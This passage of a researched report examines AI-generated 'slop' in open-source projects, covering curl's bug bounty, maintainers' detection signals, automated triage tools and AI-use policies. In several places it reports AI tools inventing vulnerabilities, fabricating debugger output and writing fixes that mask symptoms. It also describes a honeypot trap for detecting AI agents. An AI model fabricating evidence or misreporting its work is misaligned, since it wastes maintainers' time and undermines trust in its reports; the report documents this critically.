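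The burden has led some volunteers to withdraw. On the mailing list for open-source mentors that Afroz and colleagues examined, one mentor wrote that several groups under the Python umbrella were taking the year off because of burnout. Another said their organisation had blocked contributors for the first time in its ten years, and a third had stopped assigning tasks to newcomers. These changes harm honest beginners as well as maintainers.

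### What AI gives back

The same maintainers often benefit from AI in their own work. Respondents to the Linux Foundation's survey estimated that it cuts the time they spend writing code by 52%, and Zorz reports that they estimated a saving of more than 40% on review. The complaints about longer reviews can also be true, because a maintainer may get through each pull request faster with AI's help while the queue grows and each submission goes through more rounds of questions. Three in four maintainers use AI tools to help vet what they receive, usually to summarise a change or look for errors in its logic.

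These are respondents' impressions of their own speed, and the time savings shrink as the work gets harder. On the most complex tasks, 21% said AI made them slower. The people who save time also aren't necessarily the ones who review the work.

Most maintainers (71%) said that AI makes it easier for newcomers to start contributing, but only 13% said it had improved trust in their community, and 53% said it hadn't. Maintainers were more likely to think that new contributors now need more mentoring than that they need less.

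Many projects had no rules for AI-assisted contributions. Of the 119 people who answered a question about policy, 35% said their project formally permits such contributions and 10% said it bans them. Another 23% said their project planned to write a policy, and 32% said it had neither a policy nor plans for one. The Foundation's summary says one project in three has a formal policy, but this seems to leave out the bans, which would bring the share to 45%. Rudra adds that 26% of projects have no means of verifying AI-assisted contributions.

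So far, there is little sign that slop is getting into important software in large amounts. The analyst firm RedMonk examined about 24,000 commits (saved sets of changes) that 15 critical infrastructure projects made in the first half of 2026, and found proof of machine authorship in only a few dozen. This is a minimum, because generated code that a developer pastes in without mentioning it looks the same as typed code. The count also covers only code that the projects accepted. If maintainers are rejecting slop, as RedMonk suspects, the count doesn't reflect the time they spend doing so.

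### A severe problem for a few projects?

Raskin and colleagues conclude from the small number of projects with labelled cases that slop may be less severe across open source than it appears to the maintainers who face it directly. They accept that those maintainers have good reason to feel overwhelmed.

The concentration is partly an effect of labelling habits. In Transformers and Click, maintainers flagged nearly half of the cases without giving a reason, which suggests that they use the label to dispose of slop quickly. Another project could reject just as many pull requests without labelling them and not appear in the count. Slop appears more evenly spread in the survey, where estimates of 31% for large projects and 25% overall suggest that smaller projects get a fair amount too.

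The same share of slop creates more work for a project that receives more pull requests. A small library that receives four outside pull requests a month, one of them slop, loses an hour at most. A famous project with 400 a month and the same share gets 100 slop pull requests. Large projects have more reviewers, but the survey's respondents from large projects reported the most slop, the fastest growth and the most complaints about slow reviews. The claim that slop is severe for a few projects and mild for most is therefore probably right about the amount of work, but less certain to be right about the proportion of bad submissions.

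This is only partly reassuring, because the projects that receive the most slop tend to be ones that much other software relies on. The problem could also still be spreading. In May 2026, 14 projects flagged slop for the first time, the most in any month, though only six did so in June and four in July.

### Contributions that improved

Some maintainers now find AI-assisted pull requests useful. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, Miguel de Icaza (2026) estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI. SwiftTerm is a seven-year-old software library for building terminals, the windows in which people type commands to a computer. At first, the AI-written fixes he came across hid a bug's symptoms without fixing its cause. In one person's copy of the project, an autonomous agent had tried to fix all of SwiftTerm's open issues in rapid succession,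 and none of the results were worth merging.

He writes that over the past year such fixes have gone from plainly wrong to in "the right ballpark". People who would once have sent him a bug report, which he might not have had time to deal with, now send a detailed patch. Even a flawed patch shows him that a real user hit a real problem and gives him a place to start.

He does a good deal of work to get this benefit. Before he reads a contributor's patch line by line, he has Claude and ChatGPT review it, and he says they find design flaws that would take him hours to trace. He passes their findings on to the contributor, or finishes the patch himself if its author has disappeared. He pays for the models, since not every casual contributor can afford the best ones.

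De Icaza still has trouble with people he calls "Promptsplainers", who trust a model's confident explanation over a maintainer's experience. He says even an occasional encounter can enrage a maintainer. A small number of slop submissions can therefore do a lot of harm to morale.

SwiftTerm may also attract better contributors than most projects. Few people outside its field would recognise its name on a CV, so someone who sends it a patch has probably run into the bug they are fixing. A project as well known as Transformers attracts many more people who want the credit. De Icaza acknowledges that his way of reviewing would be hard to use in large projects whose few core maintainers are already overstretched. But by April 2026, curl had described a similar improvement in the security reports it receives.

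## Why did curl stop paying for security reports, and what happened next?

Stenberg ended curl's bug bounty on 31 January 2026 because too many people were reporting flaws that did not exist. Within three months, slop had almost disappeared from curl's queue, while reports were arriving twice as fast as in 2025 and many described real bugs. Ending the payments may not be the main reason for these changes, because curl moved its reports to another platform at the same time and AI tools for finding flaws were improving quickly.

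### The cost of a false report

A maintainer can close a bad patch for almost any reason, such as not wanting the feature. Closing a security report unread is much riskier, because attackers may be able to use a real flaw against everyone who runs the software. Stenberg adds that he and some of his colleagues sell support for curl under contracts that oblige them to provide secure releases. Security reports therefore come before nearly all other work, including fixing bugs that annoy users.

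A false security report also takes longer to judge than a patch. Reviewers can see which lines a patch changes, but to reject a report, somebody has to follow code that has already passed curl's tests until they are confident that the reported failure can't happen.

In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that each private report took three or four of the seven people on the security team between 30 minutes and three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report, compared with the 45 minutes assumed for a patch in the earlier worked example. Eight reports had arrived in the previous week, and some of the team had perhaps three hours a week for curl.

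### A buffer overflow that did not exist

Stenberg first complained publicly in January 2024, in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*. His main example was a report that arrived on 28 December 2023. The sender said there was a buffer overflow in curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol for two-way connections over the web. A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, and attackers can sometimes use it to take control of a computer.

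The report was neat and detailed, written in proper English, and proposed a fix. Stenberg had never dealt with the sender, who had a decent reputation score on HackerOne. He sent a standard acknowledgement and started reading the code. Nineteen minutes later, he had read it three times without finding the overflow, so he asked the sender where and how it would happen. The answers contained more invented details. He asked again several times and closed the report that afternoon.

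One reader commenting on the post suggested that the sender's tool had flagged strcpy, a function that copies text without checking whether it fits, because it is a common cause of overflows. The surrounding code had already made that check, but the tool had apparently missed it.

Stenberg found another false report from the same period much easier to dismiss. Its sender claimed that details of a serious curl flaw had leaked before their planned publication, and mentioned having used Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. The claim would have taken longer to refute if the sender had written it better and not mentioned Bard.

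Later reports included fake evidence. In the slides for his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg dissects one that attributed the problem to a function that doesn't exist in curl, described a crash that never happened, and included made-up output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. Real debugger output would have saved the team work by showing them where to look.

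### Questions, bans and ridicule

The bounty had worked well for years. curl started it in April 2019 and typically paid about $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one. The table gives the running totals that Stenberg published in his first complaint, in *curl bug-bounty stats*, in a social media post marking six years of the bounty, in *Death by a thousand slops*, and in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026).

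| Date | Reports received | Flaws confirmed | Rewards paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 415 | 64 | over $70,000 |
| Late 2024 | 477 | 73 | $84,260 |
| April 2025 | 520 | 78 | not given |
| July 2025 | not given | 81 | over $90,000 |
| January 2026 | not given | 87 | over $100,000 |

The curl team confirmed more than 15% of reports in earlier years but fewer than 5% in 2025. By July 2025, Stenberg put slop at about 20% of the year's submissions. At two reports a week, that is only about 11 slop reports out of roughly 55, of which about three described genuine flaws. Many of the rest were what he called "human slop", bad reports that he often suspected came from AI but couldn't prove. Obvious AI output was therefore only part of the bounty's problem, and a small number of reports was enough to cause it.

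In May 2025, Stenberg announced that everyone who submitted a report would have to state whether they had used AI, and that the team would instantly ban anyone whose report it judged to be slop (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said curl had not yet received a valid security report made with AI's help.

The question about AI use depended on honest answers from people who risked a ban. Even an honest answer was of little use to the team, because Stenberg has always accepted AI help with translation and phrasing. By autumn 2026, the answer would have been yes for every report.

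Bans failed because anyone can open a HackerOne account. A banned user could return under another name the following week, and many others seemed ready to send similar reports. HackerOne also lowers a user's reputation score when a project rejects a report, but that matters only to people who have built up a good score.

Public shaming was also a weak deterrent, because most people who report flaws to curl are strangers to the project and many use pseudonyms. In July 2025 Stenberg published a list of 21 slop reports, and curl made its full exchanges with reporters public once it had dealt with their reports. Stenberg also believed that many senders of slop sincerely thought they were helping, so they were unlikely to think a threat aimed at time-wasters applied to them. By September 2025, curl was getting three or four reports a week, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE*.

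### Ending the bounty

Stenberg considered charging a fee that the project would refund for good reports. He decided against it because international payments and refunds would create work and a fee would shut out some people with real findings. Dropping the rewards was simpler, though he doubted that it would stop people who thought they were being useful. In a reply on curl's mailing list, Monnerat (2025) suggested leaving HackerOne because it advertised the bounty too much.

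In January 2026 Stenberg announced that the rewards would end on the 31st and that people should send reports through GitHub's private reporting feature. He gave three reasons: slop, a general decline in human reports, and reporters who argued hard that a finding was critical but rarely helped to fix it. In a notice published at the time and quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, curl blamed the bounty for giving people "too strong incentives" to invent problems. Even with a 5% chance of success, a $500 reward is worth $25 on average, which is good pay for a few minutes with a chatbot.

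Press accounts give different totals for the programme. The Stack, a technology news site, found 82 resolved reports and $16,300 in payments on curl's HackerOne profile, while Stenberg reports 87 confirmed flaws and over $100,000. The payment totals probably differ because a separate fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, had paid the rewards for several years.

The move to GitHub lasted a month. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg called it a mistake. GitHub emailed the full text of each confidential report to the team, and the team could not publish rejected reports or label them as slop. From 1 March, curl accepted reports on HackerOne again, still without rewards. The number of reports had dropped a great deal in February. Stenberg wondered whether the move to GitHub was part of the reason, and whether returning to HackerOne would bring the slop back.

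### Real flaws in large numbers

Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (22 April 2026) that slop had stopped being a problem, and that the reports had changed in nature from the day curl returned to HackerOne. The team was again confirming about 15 to 16% of them, according to a summary of the post on daily.dev. By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. It had confirmed 12 flaws with half the time left before its next release, while the bounty had produced only six in the second half of 2025.

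Skilled people had been finding real flaws in curl with AI well before the bounty ended. In January, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to an article quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. Engineers at the security company Aisle run their own AI tools on curl's code, and in *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), Stenberg credits them with finding 35 published flaws, more than any other group or person. Aisle's employees have also written several dozen changes to curl. One of them, Joshua Rogers, was already known for finding bugs with AI when he publicly welcomed the end of the bounty.

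The most serious recent flaw was also found in an AI-assisted search. Luna Tong of Anthropic reported it on 15 September 2026, and the team confirmed it within hours. The project paid nothing for the report, which included a complete working demonstration. Stenberg explains in *A UAF turned RCE* (2026) that curl could keep using a piece of memory after releasing it, which might let a malicious server run its own code on a computer that was uploading data to it. Running code needed several unlikely conditions, so an attack would probably only crash the program, but this was the first flaw curl had rated high severity since October 2023.

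Better reports can take more of the team's time than slop did, because a detailed and plausible report takes longer to assess. According to Stenberg's slides, each one takes hours to days. AI tools are also poor at telling a vulnerability, which an attacker can exploit, from an ordinary bug. When someone scanned curl with Anthropic's model Mythos in May, the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The team agreed that one was a vulnerability. Of the other four, three described limitations that curl already documents and one was an ordinary bug.

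Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which checks open-source projects that sign up for it, gave curl a larger sample in November. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) reports the team's verdicts on 45 claimed vulnerabilities:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The one that was completely wrong recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. The other results are hard to call slop, since 41 of the 45 identified something worth fixing, but most were faults that no user had run into. About 43% of reports from earlier in the year described ordinary bugs. The comparison makes those reports look slightly better than they were, because curl had since become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability.

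### New limits in autumn 2026

curl's team took July 2026 off from vulnerability reports altogether. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg describes an immediate sense of relief, and says that no emergency occurred. He also belongs to security teams at other projects that took no break, and reports kept pouring in there.

The break did not solve curl's problem. In October, the team received about ten new reports a day over a weekend and the days that followed. According to Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), since 26 October curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity as public issues on GitHub, and only high and critical ones stay private on HackerOne. Over 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity.

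Making reports public lets more people help with them, though each one still takes as much work. Outsiders can question a claim, write the fix or notice a similar fault nearby. However, attackers can read about minor flaws before users have a corrected version. Someone might also publish a serious flaw thinking it was minor, though Stenberg considers this unlikely because reporters almost never understate their findings.

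curl can't simply refuse minor reports. If it declines to issue a CVE for a genuine flaw, the reporter can appeal and another organisation can issue one. Stenberg has instead raised the standard for calling something a vulnerability, especially where a model has found a bizarre combination of settings that nobody is likely to use.

curl's disclosure policy also tells reporters to explain the problem briefly in their own words, without pasting long AI explanations. In his weekly email of 24 October 2026, Stenberg announced that each contributor may have only two pull requests open at once, whether or not they use AI. AI-assisted pull requests had risen steeply, and he suspected that some contributors didn't understand the code they were sending.

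By 5 December 2026, the team had 19 CVEs ready to publish with the next release and had postponed work on 25 further findings from OSS Scanner. Stenberg also reported that more people had written code for curl in 2026 than in any previous year, and he thought AI had given many of them the help and confidence to start.

### Money, tools or platform?

The curl project had dropped its rewards a month before the quality of reports changed in March, and it had also switched platforms twice. Stenberg therefore wasn't quite right when he explained the change by saying "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". The end of rewards, the platform switches and the new tooling could each have reduced slop, and they came too close together for curl's figures to separate their effects fully.

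The change of platform is the weakest explanation for the drop in slop. If people had stopped sending it only because they couldn't find the new address, it should have returned when curl went back to HackerOne in March, but it stayed low. The platform may still have mattered together with the money, as Monnerat's suggestion implies, because bounty hunters look on HackerOne for programmes that pay.

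The end of the rewards best explains when the number of reports fell. Good AI tools and heavy slop coexisted from autumn 2025 until January 2026, and reports dropped in the month after the rewards ended. But removing a reward can only make people send fewer reports. It can't explain why the total then climbed to several times its earlier level, or why the reports became more accurate.

Better tools explain both, and probably also help explain why slop stayed low. In October 2026 Stenberg was still complaining about reporters who leave everything to the AI, including the explanation. These reporters seem to check no more than the senders of 2025 did, but the bugs their models find are now usually real, and the reports often include code that demonstrates them. The end of the rewards probably caused much of the drop in February, though the evidence for this is a single month. Better tools then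 probably helped keep slop low and drove the later rise.

Other projects give some support for the role of tools. After Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon, people from more than two dozen projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python and Ruby, said they were also seeing many high-quality, AI-assisted reports. These projects are very unlikely to have all changed their rewards that spring, so changes in rewards probably don't explain the shared trend. The poll was informal, though, and didn't measure how much slop those projects had received before. Axios also found volunteer maintainers who were still receiving floods of vague reports from AI agents in 2026.

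Bounties alone were evidently not enough to bring a flood of reports. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid for reports, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, over the four quarters before curl's announcement. The number of reports to curl rose sharply, while the numbers for the other projects stayed flat or fell slightly. Something else about curl attracted people, perhaps its fame, though Stenberg says he doesn't know what it was. Another project that drops its rewards might therefore see little change in slop.

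Not every project can count on keeping its good reporters after it stops paying them. Stenberg feared that ending curl's rewards would drive away skilled researchers, but curl has since received more valid reports than ever. Companies that sell AI security tools gain publicity from finding flaws in software like curl, which runs on billions of devices. A flaw in an obscure library brings them much less attention, so a bounty may be the main reason anyone looks for one there.

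HackerOne can measure the effect of bounties better than curl can. If it extended its comparison through 2026 and counted rejected reports as well as the total, it could show whether slop also fell in the programmes that kept paying.

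## How do maintainers recognise slop in code contributions?

curl's team usually had to read the code before it could call a security report false. Maintainers often reject a pull request on much less evidence, such as a failed build, a new account or a description that sounds like a chatbot. Anyone can confirm that a build failed, but people can disagree about how a description sounds.

### The reasons maintainers gave

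Raskin and colleagues read the discussions of 1,779 flagged pull requests and recorded each reason a maintainer or bot gave for flagging or closing them. Some pull requests had several reasons.

| Type of reason | Given by maintainers | Given by bots |
|---|---|---|
| Basic checks | No proof of testing 67, failed build 42, AI signature 7 | No proof of testing 10 |
| Bad code | Incorrect fix 64, possibly malicious 3 | |
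| Already done | Duplicate 76, issue already fixed 18, replaced by another pull request 12 | |
| Unaware of the project | Pointless 92, speculative 46, issue assigned to someone else 15, trivial 5 | Issue assigned to someone else 1 |
| Unreasonable change | Made no sense 122, inconsistent 49, too large or small 37, low quality 36 | Low quality 4 |
| Broken rules | AI policy 141, contribution guidelines 88, misuse of the project 13 | Contribution guidelines 79 |
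| Sender | Profile 82, never replied 20 | Profile 12 |
| Personal judgement | "Looks AI to me" 117, opposition to AI 9 | Looks AI 54 |
| No reason | 439 | |

Raskin and colleagues write that most flagged pull requests got no explanation, but they count only 439 such cases, about a quarter of the total, and 339 of those came from Transformers and Click. The real number may be higher, because some cases apparently have no entry. The entries add up to 1,760, fewer than the pull requests they cover. Tired maintainers may have stopped explaining their decisions, or may have a policy of not answering slop.

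Excluding the unexplained cases, maintainers gave 1,161 reasons. Raskin and colleagues consider failed builds, missing proof of testing, broken rules and work on somebody else's issue verifiable. These make up 366 of the reasons, just under a third. That share overstates how many can be verified, because many violations of AI policies depend on a guess that the sender used AI. For example, Click's maintainers closed pull request 3651 under a rule that forbids any use of generative AI. If a sender doesn't admit to using it, a maintainer has to infer it from other signs.

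### Failed builds, missing tests and duplicates

A failed build is the easiest signal to check. Pull request 51538 to Electron, a framework for desktop applications, did not compile. This shows that the change is broken, but a careful contributor's first attempt can fail too. Even automated checks use resources. In *Defending Open Source from "AI" Slop*, Sviatoslav (2026), who maintains several Python projects, lists computing wasted on automated tests among the hidden costs of slop.

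Slop often passes the tests. Ruiz (2026), in *Stay away from my trash!*, describes AI-written pull requests to the drawing tool tldraw that looked good and passed every check. His team had started merging some of them before he noticed a pattern.

Some projects ask for proof that a person has tried the change. Refined GitHub, a browser extension, asks for a screenshot, and its maintainers flagged pull request 9561 because it had none. Taking a screenshot requires almost no effort from someone who has run the code. But curl received reports with invented debugger output, so proof of testing can be fake.

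Duplicates are also fairly easy to identify. Click's pull request 3494 repeated changes from one that was already open, and pull request 5169 to OctoPrint, which controls 3D printers, addressed an issue that the project had already fixed. Honest contributors can also submit duplicates if they don't know about each other's work, so duplication is a good reason to close a pull request but weak evidence that it is slop.

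Hugging Face's *Extracting Signal from the Noise* (2026) describes the problem at Transformers, a library the company maintains. Ten or twenty pull requests often appear within hours of a visible bug report. One issue called for the same mechanical change across the library, and 39 contributors each sent a nearly identical pull request for a different model file. These weren't strictly duplicates, and the issue had arguably invited them, but a maintainer would have had to do the same thinking 39 times.

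### Changes that misread the project

Maintainers need to know the project to spot a change based on a misunderstanding of it. Pull request 44652 to Transformers tried to fix code that was working as intended. Pull request 41921 to vLLM, a program for running language models, changed code that the project was already phasing out. In pandas, a Python library for data analysis, the description of pull request 63093 didn't match its changes. Maintainers judged that 122 flagged pull requests made no sense, which was the most common complaint about the changes themselves.

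The misunderstanding behind a bad contribution can start with the maintainer. Ruiz began receiving well-presented fixes for bugs that did not exist, and traced them to his own script, which used Claude to expand his hurried notes into full bug reports. Claude sometimes invented the bug, and contributors' agents wrote fixes without checking that it was real. Ruiz says somebody should have read the issue and decided whether it made sense. But a beginner working without AI could also have trusted a professional-looking report on the project's own page.

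A link to an issue is therefore a poor sign of quality. Two-thirds of the flagged pull requests had one.

### Tool signatures

Coding agents often sign their work, for example by adding a "Co-Authored-By: Claude" line to a commit message. An AI signature on a commit showed that AI was used in pull request 12819 to freqtrade, a cryptocurrency trading program. Pull request 45076 to Transformers still contained a message that a model had left in the source code.

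Maintainers gave a signature as a reason in only seven cases, probably because it shows that someone used AI but not whether they checked the result. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* found agents' signatures on 21% of the public GitHub pull requests it sampled in late October 2026. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) found them less often in 5,682 repositories behind widely used software, but the share of commits with one rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026.

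A missing signature is even weaker evidence, because users can remove it. Claude Code lets them replace the line with any text, and Cursor, another coding agent, lets them turn it off (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Agent or Human?*). In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) found marks of AI use in at least 5% of 6,618 pull requests that researchers had classed as human. A rule against signed work would mostly catch people who are open about using AI.

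### The sender's account

Some maintainers look at the sender before the code. McGugan believes a fairly small number of people produce most slop pull requests, which arrive in batches from accounts with dozens or even hundreds of pull requests to other projects. Ruiz saw the same pattern, and found that these contributors also left suspiciously short gaps between commits, ignored the project's pull request template, and abandoned even large pull requests because they hadn't signed the contributor agreement.

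Maintainers gave the sender's profile as a reason in 82 cases. One was pull request 2417 in pip-tools, a tool for managing Python packages, which came from a new account that had opened several pull requests in a short time. vLLM's maintainers banned the sender of pull request 37389.

A burst of submissions is better evidence of slop than a new account, because every beginner starts with a new account but few send dozens of pull requests to unrelated projects in a week. Contributors with old accounts can also send unwanted work, as the one who sent Neil the spelling corrections did.

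Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) found in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* that the submitter's attributes were the dominant factor in whether projects merged a pull request, for both human and AI-written ones. People with a good record probably write better code, but maintainers probably also trust familiar names, so merge rates alone aren't enough to tell how well a submitter's profile predicts the quality of a change.

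### "Looks AI to me"

In 117 cases a maintainer said only that the work looked AI-generated, as with pull request 6034 to the Python web framework Flask. Sviatoslav lists a confident tone, plausible code and no awareness of a project's conventions as signs. Under Jellyfin's *LLM policies*, the media server project will treat excessive unhelpful comments, tangled code and spaces on empty lines as "pure LLM output" and reject the work. Beginners' code had all of these flaws long before language models, though contributors can clean them up.

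Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request that nobody could prove was AI-generated. The maintainer of the media player open-tv closed pull request 397 as likely AI-generated. It changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. No commit carried an agent's signature, and the contributor said that AI had only autocompleted code. More than 240 people endorsed the maintainer's comment, but they had no more proof than he did. The maintainer could have refused to review such a large change, whoever wrote it.

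### How automatic triage works

Many projects automate the first check with GitHub Actions, a service that can run a script whenever someone opens a pull request. The script compares the pull request's title, description, list of changed files and sender with the project's rules. If any rule is broken, the script can post a comment, add a label or close the pull request before a maintainer looks at it.

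In Refined GitHub, a script closed pull request 9562 because its description contained no proof of testing. The web framework Django has a similar process. Wiles (2026), a member of its steering council, says in *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world* that the process works surprisingly well. For example, the comment that closed Django pull request 22017 listed what was wrong and how to fix it. Wiles advises projects to be especially kind in these messages, because they also teach newcomers how to contribute.

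Anti-Slop is a ready-made action that projects can add to their repositories. It runs a set of checks on the pull request and the sender, such as the account's age, how complete its profile is and how many of its past pull requests have been merged. The pull request fails only if the number of failed checks reaches a maximum that the project sets, so one weak sign need not block it. According to devops-actions' *Anti Slop* (2026), the checks on past merges do not run when the sender's profile is private, so a sender with a bad record can avoid them by making the profile private, unless the project also requires a public one.

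Anti-Slop can also set a trap called a honeypot. The project hides text in the form that contributors fill in, where a person is unlikely to notice or copy it. If the text appears in a description, an AI agent has probably copied it. *The PR quality score*, the published scoring rules of Postiz, a tool for scheduling social media posts, gives the heaviest weight to this trap and to failure to use the form. It also marks down pull requests that touch more than 50 files or change more than 10,000 lines. Each limit would miss at least 95% of the cases Raskin and colleagues collected, since 95% of those touched no more than 22 files and changed fewer than 1,600 lines.

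Other tools score only the sender. 2ndSetAI's *Good Egg* divides the number of pull requests a person has had merged by the number merged or closed. Someone with one merged and two closed scores 0.33, just inside the middle band. It warns maintainers about accounts less than a year old but doesn't lower their score. A wrongly closed pull request therefore lowers its sender's score in other projects too, and a string of trivial but correct typo fixes earns a high score.

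AI review bots look for slop in the change itself. When CodeRabbit first reviews a pull request, it checks for signs of low-quality AI output and adds a warning to its review comment if it finds enough of them. Projects can also have it apply a label, which it removes on GitHub if a later review finds the problem gone. According to CodeRabbit's *Slop Detection*, the feature never blocks a merge, and projects can't change its criteria or thresholds. On pull request 1478 to Nettacker, a security scanner, the bot reported "several hallmarks of a low-value contribution".

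Running a model on every pull request is expensive. When Hugging Face ran a quality filter on all incoming pull requests, it used up its AI subscriptions within hours. It also built tools that group pull requests that refer to the same issue or make similar changes, without assessing who sent them, so that a maintainer, or an agent working for one, can pick the best version. Grouping can make even bad fixes useful, because if 28 people independently send patches for the same part of the library, that part probably has a real fault.

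Automation was still rare among the flagged cases. Bots flagged or closed 119 of them. GitHub Actions accounted for 70% of these, Electron's own bot for 29% and CodeRabbit for 2%.

### How often are these tools wrong?

There seems to be no published measurement of how often these tools flag good work. CodeRabbit does not offer automatic closing because it is still gathering data and tuning its accuracy. A script can check fairly reliably whether a screenshot is missing, but not whether the change is worth having.

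The best evidence concerns a related task, telling AI-written work from human work. Horikawa and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories, removed the signatures that agents had left, and tested whether software could still identify the agents' commits. Agents had signed 5.9% of the commits in the test. The most precise detector found half of these, but only a third of the commits it flagged had been signed by agents. Its true precision is probably somewhat better, because some of the commits counted as human may be unsigned AI work.

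The detectors relied mostly on the length of the commit message. In a typical project, the median message was 73 words long for Claude Code and 10 for people. When the researchers compared commits of similar size, the main detector had only a 54% chance of rating a Claude Code commit as more likely to be AI-written than a human one, little better than guessing. Ghaleb reports better results for whole pull requests, with a score of 0.89 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. But that test used equal numbers of AI and human pull requests, and false alarms make up a larger share of flags where AI work is rarer. Ghaleb also found that analysing the code as well as the descriptions and commit messages barely improved detection.

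If maintainers rely on the same cues, they often decide that a contribution "looks AI" because its description is long and tidy. Even a perfect detector would only show that a person used AI, which most projects that accept careful AI-assisted work allow.

### Newcomers and non-native speakers

Checks based on the sender's profile put newcomers at a disadvantage by design. Good Egg skips people who have already had work merged in a project, and CodeRabbit by default exempts some authors because of their relationship to the project, so newcomers get most of the scrutiny. Hugging Face decided against blocking people by account age or past merges because that would exclude newcomers. However, a bot in its Transformers project flags some pull requests because the sender has a new account or has copied many repositories within a day.

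Judging contributions by their writing style may also penalise people who write English as a second language. If they write the code themselves but have a model translate their explanation, the text can come out polished and wordy, which makes the work look generated. typescript-eslint, a tool that checks code for mistakes, allows AI-written code but requires a person to write the description, and its maintainers closed pull request 12272 for breaking this rule. Read strictly, the rule is harder on someone who writes the code and uses a model to translate the description than on someone who generates the code and describes it in fluent English. The concern is reasonable, but there is little direct evidence of how many such contributors maintainers have turned away.

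The usual reply is that maintainers don't have time to check every change in full. Transformers received about 167 AI-written pull requests in April 2026. At 45 minutes each, reviewing them would take 125 hours, or three weeks of full-time work for one person. If bad code can pass the tests and look good, as it did for Ruiz, the sender and the style may be the only evidence left that maintainers can check quickly.

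This justifies using these signals to decide which pull requests to read first. It is a weaker case for closing one, because a mistake then harms the sender much more. Horikawa and colleagues similarly consider their detectors good enough to prioritise commits for review but not to label them. Closing is easier to defend when the sender can fix the problem, as a newcomer can by adding a missing screenshot in a few minutes, than when the signal is something they can't change, such as the age of their account.

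### Disclosure and protest

Contributors disclosed AI use from the start in only 13.9% of the flagged pull requests, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked. Non-disclosure can itself be a reason for rejection, as in pull request 13161 to freqtrade, whose rules require contributors to declare AI use. But Raskin and colleagues didn't collect ordinary pull requests for comparison, so we can't tell from their figures whether people who send slop disclose less than others. Some contributors who disclosed nothing may not have used AI, and some projects may not have asked for disclosure.

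Senders protested in about 73 cases (4.1%). They questioned the decision, denied using AI, asked the maintainers to reopen the pull request or insulted them. Raskin and colleagues see the low rate as partial reassurance that maintainers weren't often mistaking beginners' work for slop.

This is weak reassurance, because protesting takes effort and confidence. A newcomer whose first contribution is labelled slop within hours may simply leave, especially if nobody gave a reason they could dispute. The count also covered only comments on the pull request itself, so it would have missed complaints made by email, on social media or on pull requests that had since been deleted.

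The number of mistakes depends heavily on how many wrongly flagged senders protest. If one in five did and every protest was justified, 73 protests would mean about 365 mistakes, a fifth of all flagged cases. If they all protested and half of the 73 protests were unfounded, there would be fewer than 40 mistakes. A better test would be to have maintainers review a sample of flagged pull requests mixed with ordinary ones, without knowing who sent them or which were flagged.

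## What rules on AI use have software projects written?

Raskin and colleagues read pull requests that maintainers had flagged or closed, and the reason maintainers gave most often was a violation of the project's AI policy. These policies differ widely. The team behind the programming language Zig doesn't want contributors to use a language model even to correct the spelling of a comment. The developers of PicoClaw, an AI assistant, accept code written entirely by a model, as long as the contributor has reviewed it and says how it was made.

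### What 281 policies contain

The largest collection of these rules comes from Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*. They started with the 2,000 GitHub projects with the most stars, which users give to projects they like. They left out forks and projects with fewer than 100 commits or no commit in 2026. They then searched for AI rules in AI policy files, general contribution guidelines and instruction files for coding agents. After reading the matches and removing false ones, they had policies from 245 projects. They added 36 from well-known projects and organisations, including the Linux kernel, LLVM and Zig.

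The search found policies in about 12% of the 2,000 popular projects, compared with 45% in the Linux Foundation's survey. The survey probably attracted people from projects that had already argued about AI, while a search of project files can miss rules that a project keeps on its website, as LLVM does.

The three researchers each classified a third of the policies. To check their consistency, two of them separately classified the same 30 policies on six questions and agreed on 162 of 180 answers. The table shows the rules the 281 policies set for three kinds of contribution.

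| AI use in | Forbidden | Permitted | Encouraged | No rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 14.9% | 76.2% | 7.1% | 1.8% |
| Messages to other contributors | 27.8% | 13.9% | 0.7% | 57.7% |
| Issues, bug reports and security reports | 14.6% | 15.7% | 1.1% | 68.7% |

Most of the policies (83.3%) permit or encourage AI in code, usually with conditions. About two thirds (67.3%) require contributors to be closely involved, for example by reviewing, testing and explaining the work. Just under half (48.8%) require contributors to disclose AI use, and 43.4% hold them accountable for what they submit.

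Hora and colleagues see no early sign of a move towards restriction, because *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, an earlier study of 118 policies by two of the same researchers, found that 78% were permissive. The two studies are only loosely comparable, because the earlier one grouped projects that "discourage" AI, such as Mastodon, with those that ban it, and covered only the top 1,000 projects.

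Some of the 281 policies are also based on others. webpack's *AI Usage Policy* reuses LLVM's wording, LLVM's maintainers took some of theirs from a proposal by the Linux distribution Fedora, and the developers of rust-analyzer, a tool that helps code editors analyze Rust code, adapted their policy from that of the Python tool uv. Copying may help contributors who move between projects, but it also makes a rule's popularity weak evidence that the rule works.

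### Stricter rules for messages

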